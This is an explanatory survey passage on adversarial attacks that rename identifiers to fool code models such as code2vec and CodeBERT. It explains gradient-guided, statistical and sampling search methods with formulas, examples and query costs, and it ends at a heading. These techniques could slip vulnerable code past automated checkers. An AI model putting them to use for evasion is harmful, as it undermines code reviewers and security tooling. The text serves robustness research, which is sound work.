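# Attacks on code models that rename identifiers, and how many queries they need

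## How renaming attacks work and what a query is

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns information about it, such as whether a function contains a security flaw, whether two functions do the same job, or a one-line summary in English. Variable and function names give the model a good deal of information, as they do a human reader, but a compiler treats them only as labels. A renaming attack exploits this difference. The attacker searches for new names that make the model give a wrong answer without changing what the program does. Someone could use this to slip a vulnerable function past an automated checker or to pass off licensed code as their own, but researchers mostly use the attacks to measure how fragile the models are.

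Here, an identifier is any name the programmer chose and could replace throughout the program without changing what it does. The victim model is the model under attack.

### One renamed variable

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, give an example in C that is about as short as such an example can be:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
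    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

The function checks whether a buffer is empty. Its parameter `buffer` occurs twice, and Yang and colleagues rename both occurrences:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue)
{
    return queue->offset == 0;
}
```

A C compiler treats the parameter as the function's first argument whatever its name, so both versions compile to the same instructions. The victim model classified the first version correctly and the second incorrectly.

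The type `Buffer` and the function name `buffer_empty` stay the same. A plain search-and-replace for "buffer" would also have renamed the function and broken calls to it from other files. The name `offset` has to stay too, because it belongs to a data structure declared in another file.

Renaming an identifier changes the model's computation from the first step. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and each token selects one row from a table of learned vectors. The network computes its class probabilities from those vectors, so `queue` and `buffer` give it different numbers to start from. Many tokenizers also split unusual words, so `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. A long name can therefore change how many tokens the model receives as well as which ones. A token sometimes includes the punctuation next to a name, as in an example from *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), where `(query`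 becomes `(number`.

A renaming must follow a few rules to keep the program working as before. It must change every occurrence of the identifier within its scope (the stretch of code where that name refers to that variable) and nothing outside it. The new name must be legal in the language, which in C means it uses only letters, digits and underscores and isn't a keyword such as `for`. The new name must also not already be in use. If a Python function adds two local variables, `price` and `tax`, renaming `tax` to `price` merges them into one variable, and the function adds that variable to itself.

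Yang and colleagues enforce this strictly. They rename only local variables that the snippet itself defines, use only new names that don't already appear in it, and skip variables that share a name with a field. Other attacks rename more kinds of identifier. *Vulnerable Code Search*, for example, also covers the names of functions, macros and modules. This gives the attacker more chances to fool the model but also more ways to break the program, since a renamed function may be called from files the attacker doesn't change.

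### The attack as a search

Write $f$ for the victim model, $x$ for a program and $y$ for its true label, and suppose the model gets it right, so that $f(x) = y$. The attacker wants a program $x'$, made from $x$ by valid renaming, such that

$$f(x') \neq y.$$

Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, require an adversarial program to mislead the model, remain syntactically correct, and do exactly what the original did. A renaming that follows the rules above always meets the last two requirements. A large part of its appeal is that the attacker never has to run or analyse the program to check that it still works.

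In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong label $y_{bad}$ in advance and succeeds only if $f(x') = y_{bad}$. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) arbitrarily chose `contains` as the target for a Java sorting method that their victim model labelled `sort` with 98.54% probability. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` made the model predict `contains` with 99.97% probability.

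Every attack has to settle which identifiers to change, which new names to consider, and in what order to try them. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, pull the first two apart in a formula. Let $P$ be the program as a sequence of tokens. The altered program is

$$P' = (1 - z) \cdot P + z \cdot u,$$

where $z$ holds a 1 at each position to be changed and a 0 elsewhere, and $u$ holds the replacement token for each position. All occurrences of one identifier get a 1 together, and a limit $k$ on the number of ones keeps the change small. The attacker then looks for the pair $z$, $u$ that pushes the model furthest towards an error.

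Many attackers choose which identifiers to rename first by computing an importance ranking. They alter each identifier in turn, measure how much the model's output changes, and start with the ones that changed it most. The replacements, or candidate names, can come from the model's own vocabulary, from a language model that proposes words to fit the context, or from other people's programs. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes a version of the third approach, in which the attacker retrieves the public code least similar to the target program, collects its identifiers, and keeps those most similar to the name they would replace.

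The order of trials matters because there are so many possible combinations of names. Suppose a program has 8 identifiers and 30 candidate names for each, the number that both Yang and Du use. An attacker who works through the identifiers one at a time, keeping the best name found for each, makes at most 8 × 30 = 240 trials. But each identifier has 31 possible names (the 30 candidates and the original), so there are 31^8, or roughly 853 billion, combinations. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take 27 years. So no attacker searches exhaustively, and any practical method can miss a combination that would have worked, such as two names that fool the model only when used together.

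For program changes in general, Bielik and Vechev's *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) also says that finding the best set is so hard that the search has to be approximate.

A search can also fall between the extremes of 240 and 853 billion trials. In each round, the search in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* tests every candidate for every unsettled identifier, then fixes only the single best substitution. On the same program, with 8 identifiers and 30 candidates for each, a full run would take 240 trials in the first round, 210 in the second and so on down to 30, or 1,080 in all. Ranking the variables first also takes runs of the model. In *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) rank each variable by substituting 16 fixed names for it, which takes 128 runs for 8 variables before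 the main search begins.

Each of these trials is a query: one run of the victim model on one modified program, at the attacker's request.

### What the attacker can see

How much a query teaches the attacker depends on what comes back.

| The attacker sees | Usual term | What this gives the search |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | White-box | The direction in which a name should change |
| Attention weights | White-box, in part | A guess at which identifiers matter |
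| Class probabilities | Black-box, score-based | How close each trial came to an error |
| Only the label or the text | Black-box, label-only | Whether the trial succeeded |
| Nothing until the final attempt | Transfer from a surrogate model | Names that fooled a similar model |

A gradient shows how the model's error would change if its input changed slightly, so an attacker can use it to find a promising name among thousands without trying each one. Attention weights are numbers that set how much each token contributes to the processing of the others in a Transformer, the network design behind most current code models. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to get either kind of information. Yang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most victim models, which typically run on someone else's servers and return only answers.

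The third and fourth rows are both called "black-box", but they differ a lot in how much an attacker learns from each query. Suppose a new name lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, which leaves the model's answer unchanged. An attacker who sees probabilities knows that the name helped, keeps it and builds on it, while an attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing. Yang's and Zhang's attacks both depend on the probabilities. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) sorts attacks into white-box and black-box, which is too coarse for comparing query counts.

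Surrogate models blur the categories further. Yefet and colleagues class their method as white-box but allow that the attacker may have only a model similar to the victim. Such an attacker can query the victim, train an imitation on its outputs, find names that fool the imitation, and then try those names on the victim. The final attempt may need only one query, but training the imitation may have taken a great many. Those offline queries come before the attack on any given program, so an average per program easily omits them.

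### Success rates and query counts

The attack success rate is the share of attacked programs for which the attacker finds a working renaming. Yang and colleagues define it over a set $X$ of programs that contain at least one local variable and that the victim handles correctly:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x') \neq f(x)\}|}{|X|}.$$

Counting only attacks on correct answers is sensible, since nobody needs to fool a model that is already wrong, but the resulting success rate doesn't show how accurate the model was before the attack. One of the models Yang attacked, trained to spot vulnerable functions, was right on 63.76% of 2,732 test functions, so at most about 1,740 functions count towards the success rate. For a yes-or-no question, 64% is also not that far above guessing, and some of those correct answers were probably close calls that a small change would flip.

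Summaries need a different test, because a model can word a correct summary in many ways and any change of name may alter the wording. Du and colleagues use BLEU-4, which scores the overlap between two texts by counting matching runs of up to four words. They call an attack successful when the score between the model's new summary and the human-written reference falls to 0, a rule they take from Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation*. The models they attacked averaged only 15 to 19 points out of 100 before any attack, and a correct summary worded differently from the reference can also score 0, so success rates for summarisation and classification measure different kinds of failure.

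Average queries are the total number of queries divided by the number of programs attacked. Papers abbreviate the measure as NoQ, AMQ or QT. Failed attacks can raise the average substantially, because a failed search usually runs until it has nothing left to try. For example, if four attacks on ten 8-by-30 programs succeed after 50 queries each and the other six fail after all 240, the average is 164, and the failures account for 88% of the queries. A method can lower its average by finding names sooner or by giving up sooner, so some comparisons also need queries per success.

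The number of queries is usually said to matter because providers may charge for each one and often limit how many a user can send. Du and colleagues add that a flood of near-identical programs looks suspicious to whoever runs the model. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiments behind them don't test them. Yang, Du and Zhang all attacked models they had trained for the task themselves, so no provider charged them or monitored their queries. The queries did take computing time. Yang and colleagues report that querying the victim model took up most of the computing time in their attacks, and Du's study needed over 100 million queries for some 150,000 target programs. Developers testing their own models are in the same position, since their queries mainly use time and electricity.

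### The usual victims and datasets

Five models appear often in this research. code2vec predicts the name of a Java method from its body, which it represents as a set of paths through the syntax tree. It has one learned vector per variable name, so an attacker has to pick names from its vocabulary. CodeBERT, with 125 million parameters, was trained on millions of functions and comments to fill in hidden tokens and detect tokens that had been replaced. GraphCodeBERT has the same size and architecture but was also trained on data flow, meaning which variables pass values to which. CodeGPT (124 million parameters) was trained to predict the next token, and CodeT5 (220 million) uses one component to encode the input and another to generate text.

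Apart from code2vec, these are general models that researchers fine-tune, which means training them further on one dataset for one task, often with a small classification layer on top. "CodeBERT" in a results table therefore refers to a different victim for each task. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three such models on six datasets, which gave them 18 victims.

Much of the testing uses three datasets. BigCloneBench contains millions of pairs of Java methods, labelled by whether they do the same thing, and attack papers generally use a balanced sample with 4,000 test pairs. Devign consists of 27,318 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU, labelled vulnerable or clean. CodeSearchNet collects functions in six languages along with their comments, which serve as reference summaries. Papers on the same task can use different datasets, however. Du and colleagues tested vulnerability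 detection on a Java test suite from the security group OWASP, where their CodeBERT was right 98.70% of the time, compared with 63.76% for Yang's CodeBERT on Devign.

All the models in this group are small by current standards. By comparison, one model attacked in *Vulnerable Code Search* has 7.07 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as CodeBERT. *XOXO* (2025) uses semantics-preserving changes such as renaming to attack the large language models inside AI coding assistants.

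## White-box attacks that choose names by gradient, 2020 to 2022

An attacker who has the victim model's gradients can rank every name in the model's vocabulary in a single calculation and test only the top few. Yefet and colleagues used this idea in DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), released in 2019 and published in 2020.

### How DAMP picks a name

Training a neural network involves calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures the network's error, and then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. DAMP keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead.

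The loss has no derivative with respect to a name, because the model stores the name as a row number in its table of learned vectors, and a row number can't change by a fraction. Yefet and colleagues therefore write the name as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each name in the vocabulary. The current name's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this vector by the table gives the same row as before, but the loss now has a derivative with respect to every entry.

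Write $\bar{v}$ for the one-hot vector of the current name, $J$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the model's weights, $c$ for the program and $\eta$ for the step size. To push the model towards a chosen wrong label $y_{bad}$, the attacker computes

$$v' = \bar{v} - \eta \, \nabla_{\bar{v}} J(\theta, c, y_{bad}),$$

which lowers the loss for that label. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer raises the loss for the correct label $y$ instead:

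$$v' = \bar{v} + \eta \, \nabla_{\bar{v}} J(\theta, c, y).$$

After the gradient step, the vector is no longer one-hot, so the attacker takes the name with the largest entry. Suppose the vocabulary has four names, and the gradient for the chosen label is 0.2 for `array`, −1.5 for `ttypes`, −0.3 for `item` and 0.4 for `count`. With a step size of 1, subtracting the gradient from the one-hot vector for `array` gives 0.8, 1.5, 0.3 and −0.4, so the attacker picks `ttypes`.

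This is fast because of the chain rule. If $e_w$ is the learned vector of a name $w$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the point where the variable's vector enters the network, summed over its occurrences, then the entry for $w$ is just

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \bar{v}_w} = e_w \cdot g.$$

The attacker runs the program through the model once (a forward pass) and works back from the loss to get $g$ (a backward pass). The attacker then multiplies $g$ by the table once to score every name.

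The scores are only estimates because they are calculated as if the loss changed linearly between the old name's vector and the new one's, which may be far apart. So the attacker renames the variable, checks the model's answer, and if the attack hasn't worked, computes a new gradient from the new name and repeats. The width limits how many top-ranked names the attacker tries at each step, and the depth limits the number of steps. Yefet and colleagues used a width and depth of 2 for code2vec, which allows up to two names in the first step and four in the second. They changed at most one variable per program.

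### What DAMP achieved

The other two models attacked, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, are graph neural networks, which represent a program as a graph of connected elements. Given C# code with a blank, both models choose which of two to five variables belongs there. They process names character by character, so the attack uses the gradient to choose individual characters, producing names like `scsqbhj`. In one example, giving that name to a local variable in a different method made GGNN fill a blank with `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`, which still compiles but introduces a bug.

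Yefet and colleagues report robustness, the share of correctly handled programs that survive the attack. Subtracting it from 100 gives these success rates:

| Victim | Goal | DAMP | Baseline without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Any wrong label | 94.0% | 65.9% (random names) |
| code2vec | Chosen label, mean of ten | 38.5% | 28.2% (names typical of the label) |
| GGNN | Any wrong variable | 42.0% | 3.8% (random characters) |
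| GGNN | Chosen variable | 31.0% | 2.2% (random characters) |
| GNN-FiLM | Any wrong variable | 16.5% | 4.4% (random characters) |
| GNN-FiLM | Chosen variable | 12.4% | 3.8% (random characters) |

The baselines had as many trials as DAMP, so the comparison is fair. DAMP's 94% success rate on code2vec is less impressive given that random names from the vocabulary already fool the model about two-thirds of the time, so the gradient adds 28 percentage points. The gradient makes a larger relative difference on the graph models, where random characters almost never work, but DAMP also fails on most programs there.

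The abstract's "up to 89%" for targeted attacks is also the best case, from the label `mergeFrom`. The success rate for `clear` was 17.2%. For four of the ten labels, DAMP did worse than a simple baseline that picks the variable names most strongly associated with the target label in the training data. For `run`, the baseline succeeded 59.1% of the time and DAMP 48.5%.

Two further results limit how useful DAMP would be to a real attacker. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their examples transferred between models trained on the same data, for instance from GNN-FiLM to GGNN, so attacking a surrogate model instead of the victim may not work. The names also tend to stand out. A simple filter finds the variable whose vector is furthest from those of the other names in the method and hides it if it is too far away. This cut the untargeted success rate on code2vec from 94%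 to about 26% and lowered the model's accuracy by about 2%. However, the attacker in that test didn't know about the filter, and one that did could have avoided names that would trigger it.

### One paper, two attacks

In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) wanted to train models to withstand changes like these, so they needed an attack to train them against. Later papers cite the work under either Ramakrishnan's or Henkel's name. For example, *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) lists it as a 2022 conference paper by Henkel and others.

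They also disagree about what access it needs. Du and colleagues call it AVERLOC and class it as black-box, and Yefet and colleagues write that it doesn't use gradients, but Srikant and colleagues describe it as an extension of DAMP. The disagreement comes from a change between versions. In the first, Ramakrishnan and colleagues generated seven altered copies of each program in advance, with random names where a change needed a new name, and kept the copy on which the model's loss was highest. They mentioned gradient-guided changes only as future work.

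The attack in the revised version, from later that year, puts placeholders in the altered program and fills them with a single DAMP step. It averages the gradient over all occurrences of a placeholder, takes the highest-scoring token, and gives different placeholders different tokens. Later papers on gradient attacks use this white-box attack as their baseline. Only the attack in the first version and the random adversary that the revised version keeps for comparison are black-box.

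Comparison with that random adversary gives a second measure of how much gradients help. The attacked models predict a function's name from its body. They are seq2seq, which reads the program as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq, which reads paths through its syntax tree. They are scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that were predicted. Averaged over both models and four Java and Python datasets, one random change lowered F1 by 9.6 points and one gradient-guided change lowered it by 15.4. Five random changes lowered it by 15.3 points, about as much as one gradient-guided change, while five gradient-guided changes lowered it by 22.7.

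Most of this damage came from changes other than renaming. The eight kinds of change also include inserting print statements and wrapping the program in error-handling code. *STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2020) quotes separate figures for code2seq on a Java dataset. Gradient-guided renaming of variables lowered F1 from 0.414 to 0.389, while inserting a print statement lowered it to 0.312. Using the most damaging single change for each program lowered it to 0.246. An inserted string can contain any text the attacker chooses, which may be why it does more harm than a new variable name.

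### Choosing the place as well as the name

Ramakrishnan and colleagues optimise the new text but choose its location at random. Srikant and colleagues optimise both. In their formula, $z$ marks the positions to change and $u$ holds the replacement tokens. Both contain only zeros and ones and can't change gradually, so the search allows fractions. For example, a position can be 0.7 selected, and its replacement can be 60% `world` and 40% `set`. The selections must add up to at most the limit $k$, and the shares for each replacement must add up to 1.

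In each iteration the attacker takes a gradient step and moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies these constraints:

$$(z, u)^{(t)} = \text{Proj}\left[(z, u)^{(t-1)} - \alpha \, \nabla \ell_{attack}(z, u)^{(t-1)}\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\ell_{attack}$ is a loss that falls as the model gets closer to an error. At the end, the attacker treats the fractions as probabilities and draws an actual program from them.

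Srikant and colleagues tried updating $z$ and $u$ together for 10 iterations and alternately for 3. They also noticed that the loss changes abruptly, so a gradient is reliable only close to the point where it is computed. To smooth the loss, they averaged it over 10 slightly shifted copies of $u$.

One of their examples shows what each part contributes. The victim model correctly predicts the name `call` for a Python function. Renaming a randomly chosen variable from `key` to `save` leaves the prediction unchanged, as does renaming the parameter `a`, chosen by gradient, to `copies`. With smoothing, the search renames `a` to `datetime`, and the model predicts `create`.

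Their success rate is the share of words in the predicted names that were right before the attack and wrong after it. They attacked 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java functions that a seq2seq model had named perfectly:

| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, random sites | 19.87% | 37.50% | 22.93% | 33.16% |
| Updated together | 23.32% | 41.95% | 23.26% | 33.65% |
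| Updated in turn | 23.16% | 43.53% | 25.95% | 33.41% |
| Together, with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% | 26.71% | 38.30% |
| In turn, with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% | 29.08% | 40.53% |

Here, a site is a place to edit, and all occurrences of a variable count as one site. The baseline is the gradient attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues.

The advertised 52% improvement is the method's best result, on Python with one site. The improvement is 38% on Python with five sites, and 27% and 22% on Java. Smoothing matters more than optimising the location. When the method alternates between optimising $z$ and $u$, optimising the location adds about 3 points on Python with one site, and smoothing adds another 7. On Java with five sites, optimising the location adds only a quarter of a point.

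Srikant and colleagues also report that random edits at random locations had a success rate of exactly 0.00% in all four settings, which is hard to believe. On the same Python dataset and the same type of model, the random adversary of Ramakrishnan and colleagues lowered F1 from 34.3 to 29.3 with one change and to 25.2 with five. Srikant and colleagues attacked only functions that the model named perfectly, and it was probably more confident about those, which could explain part of the difference. But it would still be surprising if no word in the predicted names changed across thousands of functions. The gain over the gradient baseline is therefore better evidence for the method than the gain over random edits.

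The success rates don't measure renaming alone either, because the attack can also rename object fields, rewrite true and false values, and insert print statements and dead code (code that has no effect on the result). Leaving out print statements lowers the best one-site result on Python from 30.25% to 26.46%, but Srikant and colleagues give no figure for renaming by itself.

### Token statistics instead of gradients

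STRATA, the attack by Springer and colleagues, relies on a pattern in the token vectors that code2seq learns, and uses no gradients. The vectors are short for rare tokens, longer for more common ones, and short again for the most common, where length is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Springer and colleagues attribute this to the model seeing rare tokens too seldom to learn much from them, and to the most common tokens carrying little information about any particular function.

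code2seq splits a name into tokens and adds up the vectors of the first five, so a name made of tokens with long vectors has a large effect on the input. The attack follows directly from this:

1. Pick a local variable at random.
2. Draw a token at random from a list of those with the longest vectors.
3. Write it five times in a row and use the result as the new name.

If the token is `index`, the variable becomes something like `indexIndexIndexIndexIndex`. Repeating one token works better than combining five different ones because the sum of the vectors is longest when they all point the same way.

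To make the list, the attacker needs access to the model's table of vectors. A second version of the attack uses the most frequent tokens in the training data instead, so the attacker needs only that data, or perhaps similar code. Neither version runs the victim model to choose a name for a particular program, but Springer and colleagues set the length of the list separately for each model, which presumably took some runs beforehand.

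When the model trained on the largest of the three Java datasets was tested on methods from the smallest, the vector list lowered its F1 from 0.608 to 0.360 and the frequency list lowered it to 0.388. Averaged over four models, the frequency list caused about 95% as large a drop as the vector list, so the attack is almost as effective without access to the vectors. Much of the drop comes from repeating the token. Five copies of a token drawn from the whole vocabulary cause 47% of the drop, while a single copy of a token from the vector list causes 25%.

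After variable renaming by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, code2seq kept 93.9% of its original F1. After the attack by Springer and colleagues, it kept 74.4% with the vector list and 77.2% with the frequency list. Springer and colleagues conclude that their method beats every gradient attack they compared except the worst-case change. This holds for the vector list, but the frequency list was slightly less effective than inserting print statements, which left 75.3%.

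The gradient attack fills each placeholder with one token, while the rival method uses five. When Springer and colleagues used a single token from the vector list on a model trained on the same dataset, the model kept 98% of its F1, so the gradient appears to choose better when names are of equal length. Still, their results show that an attacker doesn't need gradients if conspicuous names are acceptable. They expect the pattern to hold for other models, but they tested only code2seq, and a Transformer doesn't simply add up the vectors of a name's tokens.

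The same method can target a particular word in the predicted name by writing that word five times. With words from the vector list, this succeeded in 37.1% to 58.7% of cases, depending on the model. The test is easier than DAMP's because the word only has to appear somewhere in the prediction.

### CARROT, with and without gradients

Huangzhao Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues cited earlier, published CARROT in 2022. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) lists four variants, which rename identifiers or insert dead code, either by gradient or at random. *Security of Language Models for Code* describes the search as iterative and says CARROT's robustness measure gives tighter estimates than random baselines or MHM, a sampling attack from 2020.

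The random renaming variant was reportedly the strongest of the four against Transformer models, so *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* uses it as a black-box baseline. If that report is right, the gradient did not help against Transformers, which most later papers attack. Because of this baseline, "CARROT" in a results table can refer to either a white-box or a black-box attack, though Du and colleagues list it simply as white-box.

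*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) reports that CARROT did worse on clone detection than ALERT, the black-box attack by Yang and colleagues. CARROT fooled CodeBERT on 20.78% of test inputs, compared with 27.79% for ALERT. The figures were 3.50% and 7.96% for GraphCodeBERT, and 12.89% and 14.29% for CodeT5. However, averages over five tasks in the same paper suggest that CARROT was the stronger of the two on CodeBERT. The clone detection results are evidence about gradients only if they come from CARROT's gradient variant rather than its random one. In that case, full access to the model gave CARROT no advantage on this task over an attack that uses only probabilities.

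### What a gradient step costs

A white-box attack tests a renamed program with one forward pass, the same as a query, but needs a forward and a backward pass to compute a gradient. Timings from Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that one gradient computation takes about as long as two ordinary runs. For 200,000 altered programs, filling the placeholders by gradient took 120 minutes on code2seq, and running the model on the results took 60, although both times include some overhead.

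None of the four papers that describe these attacks in detail (CARROT aside) gives an average number of passes per attacked program. Yefet and colleagues give the width and depth of their search and say that it takes a few seconds at most. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the passes per gradient step, the number of variants tried and the running times. Srikant and colleagues give iterations and smoothing samples. Springer and colleagues call their method much cheaper than gradient attacks, which follows from its design, but their comparison contains no timings. The settings are enough to estimate the cost of a full search, counting each gradient as two runs and each test as one:

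| Attack | Gradients | Programs tested | Equivalent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP on code2vec, one variable | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| DAMP on GGNN, one variable | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| DAMP on GNN-FiLM, one variable | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, five changes | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Srikant and colleagues, updated together | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| Srikant and colleagues, in turn | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Srikant and colleagues, in turn with smoothing | 33 to 60 | 1 | 67 to 121 |
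| Springer and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The range for smoothing depends on whether the attacker also averages when updating $z$. A search that succeeds early needs fewer queries than the figure shown.

More computation doesn't always make an attack much stronger. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues increased the number of random combinations of five changes they tried from 10 to 50, the F1 of a model trained to resist attacks fell only from 29.7 to 27.4. Srikant and colleagues' best method computes at least 33 gradients per edited program, while their baseline computes one. But they found that extra iterations didn't improve the baseline, so more computation alone doesn't explain their best method's advantage.

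These estimates describe computing time and don't convert white-box runs into query counts. A query returns the model's output for one program, whereas a gradient estimates the effect of using each token in the vocabulary as a variable's name. With the 15,000-token vocabulary that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, a black-box attacker would need 15,000 queries to measure those effects for one variable, though the measurements would be exact. Some white-box runs couldn't be queries. Until the final step, Srikant and colleagues run the model on blends of several tokens, which can't be submitted to a model on someone else's server because they aren't programs.

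The conversion is also useless to an attacker who pays for each query, since a service that returns only answers doesn't offer backward passes. It makes more sense for developers testing their own models, who could reasonably compare DAMP's 12 runs for one code2vec variable with the 30 queries a black-box attacker needs to try 30 candidate names for one identifier. But even they couldn't compare queries per success across these papers, because Yefet and colleagues count a wrong label as a success, Srikant and colleagues count a wrong word, and the other two papers mainly report falls in F1.

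## Random sampling with acceptance by probability, 2020

An attacker without gradients can try names at random and keep the ones that help. Zhang, Li and colleagues built MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier) on this idea in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (2020). Huangzhao Zhang, the first author, later published CARROT with colleagues.

MHM became the usual black-box baseline. *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) uses it to test a vulnerability detector's robustness, and *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) describes it alongside DAMP as a way to generate misleading programs.

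### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

Metropolis-Hastings sampling is a statistical method, first published in 1953, for drawing random examples from a set too large to list. Each example has a weight, and one with twice the weight should turn up twice as often. Drawing directly in these proportions would require the total of all the weights, which nobody can calculate for hundreds of billions of renamed programs. The method needs only the ratio between two weights at a time.

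The sampler starts at one example and proposes a small random change. If the new example has a higher weight, the sampler moves to it. If it has half the weight, the sampler moves there half the time and otherwise stays put. Moving to lower-weight examples helps the sampler leave an example that has a higher weight than its neighbours but not a high weight overall. Over enough steps, the sampler visits each example in proportion to its weight.

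Some changes are easier to propose in one direction than in the other, and the full rule corrects for this. Write $\pi(x)$ for the weight of $x$ and $Q(x'|x)$ for the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The probability of accepting the move is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1, \frac{\pi(x')\,Q(x|x')}{\pi(x)\,Q(x'|x)}\right\}.$$

If both directions are equally likely, the $Q$ terms cancel and only the weights matter. This holds for the random-walk version, which is the most common according to the course notes in William & Mary's *Bayesian Statistics Using Sampling Methods*.

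### One iteration of MHM

In MHM, the examples are renamed versions of one program. The weight of a version $x$ is $1 - C(x)[y]$, where $C(x)[y]$ is the probability that the victim model gives to the correct label $y$. The walk therefore tends towards versions that the model is more likely to get wrong. Each iteration has four steps:

1. List the variables and functions that the program defines, and pick one at random.
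2. Draw a set of candidate names from a fixed vocabulary, leaving out identifiers the program already defines, and pick one at random.
3. Rename every occurrence and query the victim model.
4. Compute the acceptance probability, then accept or reject the new name.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the reverse renaming is about equally likely, so they drop the $Q$ terms:

$$\alpha \approx \min\left\{1, \frac{1 - C(x')[y]}{1 - C(x)[y]}\right\}.$$

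As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, and renaming `count` to `argv` lowers it to 0.80. The ratio is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, so the attacker accepts the new name. The next proposal, renaming `i` to `total`, raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.95. The ratio is now 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so the attacker accepts the change with a probability of 25%. To decide, the attacker draws a random number between 0 and 1. The draw is 0.6, which is above 0.25, so `i` keeps its name. With a draw of 0.1, the attacker would have accepted the change even though it made the model more confident in the correct label.

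Whenever the model mislabels an accepted version, the attacker saves that version as an adversarial example.

The rule is stricter when the model is more confident. A change that raises the correct label's probability from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the probability left for other labels, so the attacker accepts it only half the time. The attacker accepts a change from 0.55 to 0.60 about 89% of the time, and can therefore easily lose progress when the model is close to an error.

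Zhang and colleagues note that the walk eventually converges to the intended proportions, but this guarantee means little for an attacker who may take only a hundred steps. With 8 identifiers and a vocabulary of 5,000 names, a program has about 4 × 10^29 versions. Over a hundred steps, MHM is effectively a random search that favours improvements.

MHM is a score-based attack because the attacker needs the correct label's probability after every query. The attacker also needs a list of replacement names. DrLC's script *CodeBERT-Attack / oj-attack / main_attack.py* (2020), which runs MHM as a baseline, collects every identifier in the training set. An outsider without that data could use names from public code, though some may not be in the victim model's vocabulary. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) instead describe the list as 1,500 words drawn at random from a fixed dictionary.

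### The original experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on Open Judge, a collection of 52,000 C and C++ programs that people submitted to a programming website. The model has to identify which of 104 problems each program solves. Because these are complete programs, an attacker can rename their functions without breaking calls from other files.

Zhang and colleagues attacked an LSTM network, which reads a program as a sequence of tokens, and ASTNN, which reads its syntax tree and was the most accurate model on this dataset at the time. They used 1,000 correctly classified test programs for each model. They then generated 2,000 adversarial examples from the training set, added them to that set, retrained both models from scratch and repeated the attack.

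| | LSTM | ASTNN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 98.2% |
| Attack success rate | 71.3% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy after adversarial training | 94.0% | 98.1% |
| Attack success rate after adversarial training | 46.4% | 54.7% |

The more accurate model was also easier to fool, and one example suggests why. A program contained the variable `sushu`, romanised Chinese for "prime number", and renaming it to `maxindex` made the model assign the program to the wrong problem. Since each class consists of hundreds of solutions to the same problem, names like this can indicate which problem a program solves. Success rates on Open Judge may therefore be higher than on tasks where names are less informative.

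All of MHM's adversarial examples compiled and gave the same results as the originals on the test cases. This was its main advantage over the baseline, GeneticAttack, which replaces words in English text. GeneticAttack fooled the LSTM on 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of those altered programs were valid code, so its real success rate was 10.3%. It couldn't attack ASTNN, because ASTNN has to parse a program before classifying it.

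That comparison shows why an attack on code has to follow the rules of the language, but it's a weak test of the sampling method. Zhang and colleagues let GeneticAttack ignore those rules, and they didn't compare MHM with random renaming that followed them. Random names alone fooled code2vec about two-thirds of the time in the DAMP experiments, so some of MHM's success could come from trying many names rather than from its acceptance rule.

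Adversarial training cut MHM's success rate from 71.3% to 46.4% on the LSTM and from 92.1% to 54.7% on ASTNN, with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the retrained models against any other attack. *Security of Language Models for Code* gives 46.4% and 54.7% as MHM's success rates on the two models, but these are the rates after adversarial training.

### Where 3,000 queries come from

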